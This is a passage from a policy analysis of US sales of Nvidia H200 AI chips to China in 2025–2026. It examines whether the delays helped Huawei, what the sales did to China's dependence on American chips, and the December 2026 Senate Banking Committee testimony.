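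The limited supply of Chinese AI chips also restricted how far Chinese buyers could switch to them. Phillips-Robins cited estimates that, adjusted for performance, American companies would make at least 20 times as many AI chips as Chinese companies in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026. On those estimates, Huawei and Cambricon could fall further behind even if they expanded quickly.

In May 2026, Huang said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence," had had a record year and was now exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. razomua.media's *USA Allowed It*, a summary of Financial Times and Reuters reporting, mentions forecasts that Huawei could lead China's AI chip market in 2026.

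Both statements may be true, but neither shows that the H200 delay caused a switch. When Huang spoke, Huawei's last full year was 2025, which ended before Nvidia could have sold any H200s to China. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had also collapsed before the H200 was on offer, and Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* treats the permission as a chance to regain some of that share.

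H200 server prices on the mainland had tripled by late October, which doesn't fit Huang's claim that China had all the chips it needed. If Huawei had been meeting the demand, buyers would have had little reason to pay so much. Huang was partly talking about China's national security needs, which would take far fewer chips than its internet companies want, and he may have been right about those.

Market share is a particularly poor measure of what the delay did, because it rises for Huawei whenever Nvidia sells less. Suppose Huawei makes the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, the CNAS estimate, and sells all of them:

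- If Nvidia also delivers the 400,000 chips that Beijing approved in January, Huawei has 49% of their combined sales.
- If Nvidia delivers 89,000, roughly what its revenue to October would buy at the December price, Huawei has 81%.

Huawei would have made about the same number of chips in 2026 whether or not Chinese companies postponed their H200 orders in February. Its output depended on factory capacity and memory supply, and it could not have increased either much in response.

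New Chinese products are similarly weak evidence. Wang and Delach point out that Alibaba kept developing its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E, while Nvidia was waiting for clarity from Washington. But designing such a chip usually takes years, so Alibaba must have started long before the State Department's review. The record of American controls may have encouraged the project.

If the delay did help Chinese chipmakers, the benefits would appear later. Scarcity lets Huawei charge more and spend the extra revenue on research, and developers who rewrite their code for Huawei's chips during the delay will find it easier to buy from Huawei again. Nobody has measured either effect. Separating them from other influences would be very difficult, because Beijing was also discouraging H200 purchases, planning quotas for domestic chips and considering new subsidies. All of these pushed buyers toward domestic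 chips, and for much longer than a few weeks.

### Delay as a gain

Many critics of the H200 sales would not accept that stalling them defeated any American purpose. Chris McGuire argued in CFR's collection that controls on AI chips were the only US policy capable of slowing China's AI progress, so in his view the original policy kept working as long as no H200s were delivered. He calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026, which he thought possible, would at least triple the computing power that China could add domestically that year. China might also use the chips to build data centres around the world and compete with American cloud companies.

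The Institute for Progress estimated that, without restrictions, China would probably buy more than 2 million H200-class chips in a year, and the American lead in installed AI computing power would shrink from over tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold. That range is very wide, but even its upper end would halve the lead. Phillips-Robins, who cited the estimate, thought that selling China a couple of hundred thousand chips would leave the United States with a large advantage.

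Nvidia's sales by late October were even lower than that. Beijing kept the number down. BIS had approved a much larger quantity, more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, so the low sales are hard to credit to American export controls.

Phillips-Robins also thought that slowness could be a deliberate tactic. In May 2025 Trump had announced deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for millions of Nvidia chips. The first approvals took six months and covered 35,000 chips, reportedly in part because Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to deliver on promised investments first. Chinese buyers would struggle to tell whether the US government was using delay as leverage or was undecided, and waiting would be sensible in either case.

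The gain from delay was probably smaller than McGuire's figures suggest. Chinese developers were already renting Nvidia chips abroad and buying smuggled ones, and Phillips-Robins expected many of the first few hundred thousand H200s to replace those chips. ITIF went further, arguing that China did not need the H200 to compete because its data centres already held about a quarter of global capacity. McGuire disagreed, and the prices Chinese buyers were paying in October support his view, at least about what the companies themselves wanted.

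The change of policy weakened the US case to other governments for export controls. For years Washington had told Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan that restricting technology to China was vital to everyone's security and worth the economic cost. Phillips-Robins warned that these governments might stop bearing that cost if the United States now found it useful to sell China advanced chips. Trump's announcement was enough to do this harm, and holding back the H200s afterwards would not have undone it. Of the harms that critics attributed to inconsistency, this one depended least on what Beijing did.

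### The aim of dependence

David Sacks and Jensen Huang both wanted China to buy American chips, but they stressed different benefits. Sacks told Bloomberg that by selling China "lagging" chips "you can take market share away from Huawei", which would deprive Huawei of revenue. Huang stressed that Chinese developers would remain dependent on an American supplier if they kept writing their software for Nvidia's chips.

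Sacks himself soon concluded that Beijing had seen through this plan, and he was right that it would be difficult to carry out. Phillips-Robins expected Beijing to make companies keep buying from Huawei and let them use foreign chips only for what Chinese factories could not supply. Under that system, the H200 would take few customers from Huawei, however quickly Washington issued licences. American instability cannot have ruined the plan, because Beijing had the means and the motive to block it anyway.

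Phillips-Robins thought the plan would have a better chance if Washington also stopped more chipmaking machines from reaching China, so that Huawei would lose both its customers and its means of making chips. But the key machines come from the Dutch company ASML, and the Dutch government had less reason to cooperate after the H200 decision. Here the inconsistency did hurt the strategy, through its effect on allies rather than on Chinese buyers.

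Huang's aim is harder to judge, because Chinese developers stayed on Nvidia's platform to a considerable extent without the H200. They rented its chips overseas and reportedly ordered more than 3 million of its weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards. The biggest American threat to this dependence in 2026 was the November rule on overseas data centres, because renting abroad was one of the main ways Chinese companies still used Nvidia's best products.

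China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, but the more likely a cutoff seems, the more reason China has to find another supplier. Washington used the threat on the H20 in 2025, and Chinese commentators were still citing it a year later. A steadier policy would have made American chips more attractive to depend on. But to make that policy believable, Washington would have had to give up much of the freedom to revoke licences that made the dependence useful.

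Howell traced the damage back beyond the H200, writing for CSIS that the controls introduced since October 2022 had "induced China to accelerate" its efforts to become self-sufficient in chips. Phillips-Robins argued that China's strategy of replacing foreign technology long predates those controls. Both can be right, because the controls could have sped up a strategy already under way, but the two views differ on what Washington could have achieved by restraint. If Howell is right, China's chip industry would have developed more slowly under fewer controls. If China would have pursued its strategy regardless, the main effect of fewer controls would have been more American chips in China in the meantime.

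### The dispute returns

The argument over Huang's thesis resumed in November 2026, for reasons that had little to do with the H200. Huang returned to Nvidia 11 days after resigning, at Trump's urging, according to AsiaOne. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, wanted to know how the woman with whom Huang had admitted an affair had "influenced Nvidia's philosophy" and, through it, American export controls. But Huang had been lobbying for access to China for years, and his private life has no bearing on whether his argument is right.

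Huang (2026) repeated to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else. The H200 policy was consistent with both principles, at least on paper, because it offered China an older chip and capped the quantity.

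The senators were not receptive. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales. Scott's specific complaints were about ways around the licensing system: smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access. They are a reason for better enforcement, but don't bear directly on whether licensed H200s would make China dependent.

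Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator who regretted that the United States had let foreign rivals dominate rare earths and drug ingredients, was more sympathetic to Huang. Huang replied that China benefited from American reliance on its rare earths, and that America benefited in the same way from the world's reliance on its technology. Bolt (2026), in *Jensen Huang Backs Selling Chips to China*, an opinion piece for the conservative site Townhall, thought this exposed a contradiction among critics who fear dependence on China but dismiss China's dependence on America.

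The point about leverage is fair, but Cramer raised the subject because he wanted the American dependence to end, and Chinese officials have likewise concluded that China should stop depending on Nvidia. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this objection in a January blog post quoted by AsiaOne. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote, because China would build its own industry anyway and the chips would help it in the meantime. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in their having fewer chips, and Huang has one in selling them more.

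Opinions differed even within the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, defended export controls as important to preserving America's advantages over China. His colleague Jason Hsu called the H200 decision sensible, arguing that data centres, power supply and speed of deployment now matter more than denying China any particular chip.

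Huang and Amodei agree that Beijing wants to replace Nvidia, but disagree about whether chip sales to China would slow that effort. Testing this would require letting Chinese companies buy American chips freely for several years and seeing whether Huawei lost customers and developers. Nvidia's licensed revenue by October would have bought roughly 90,000 H200s, far too few to show that either man is right.
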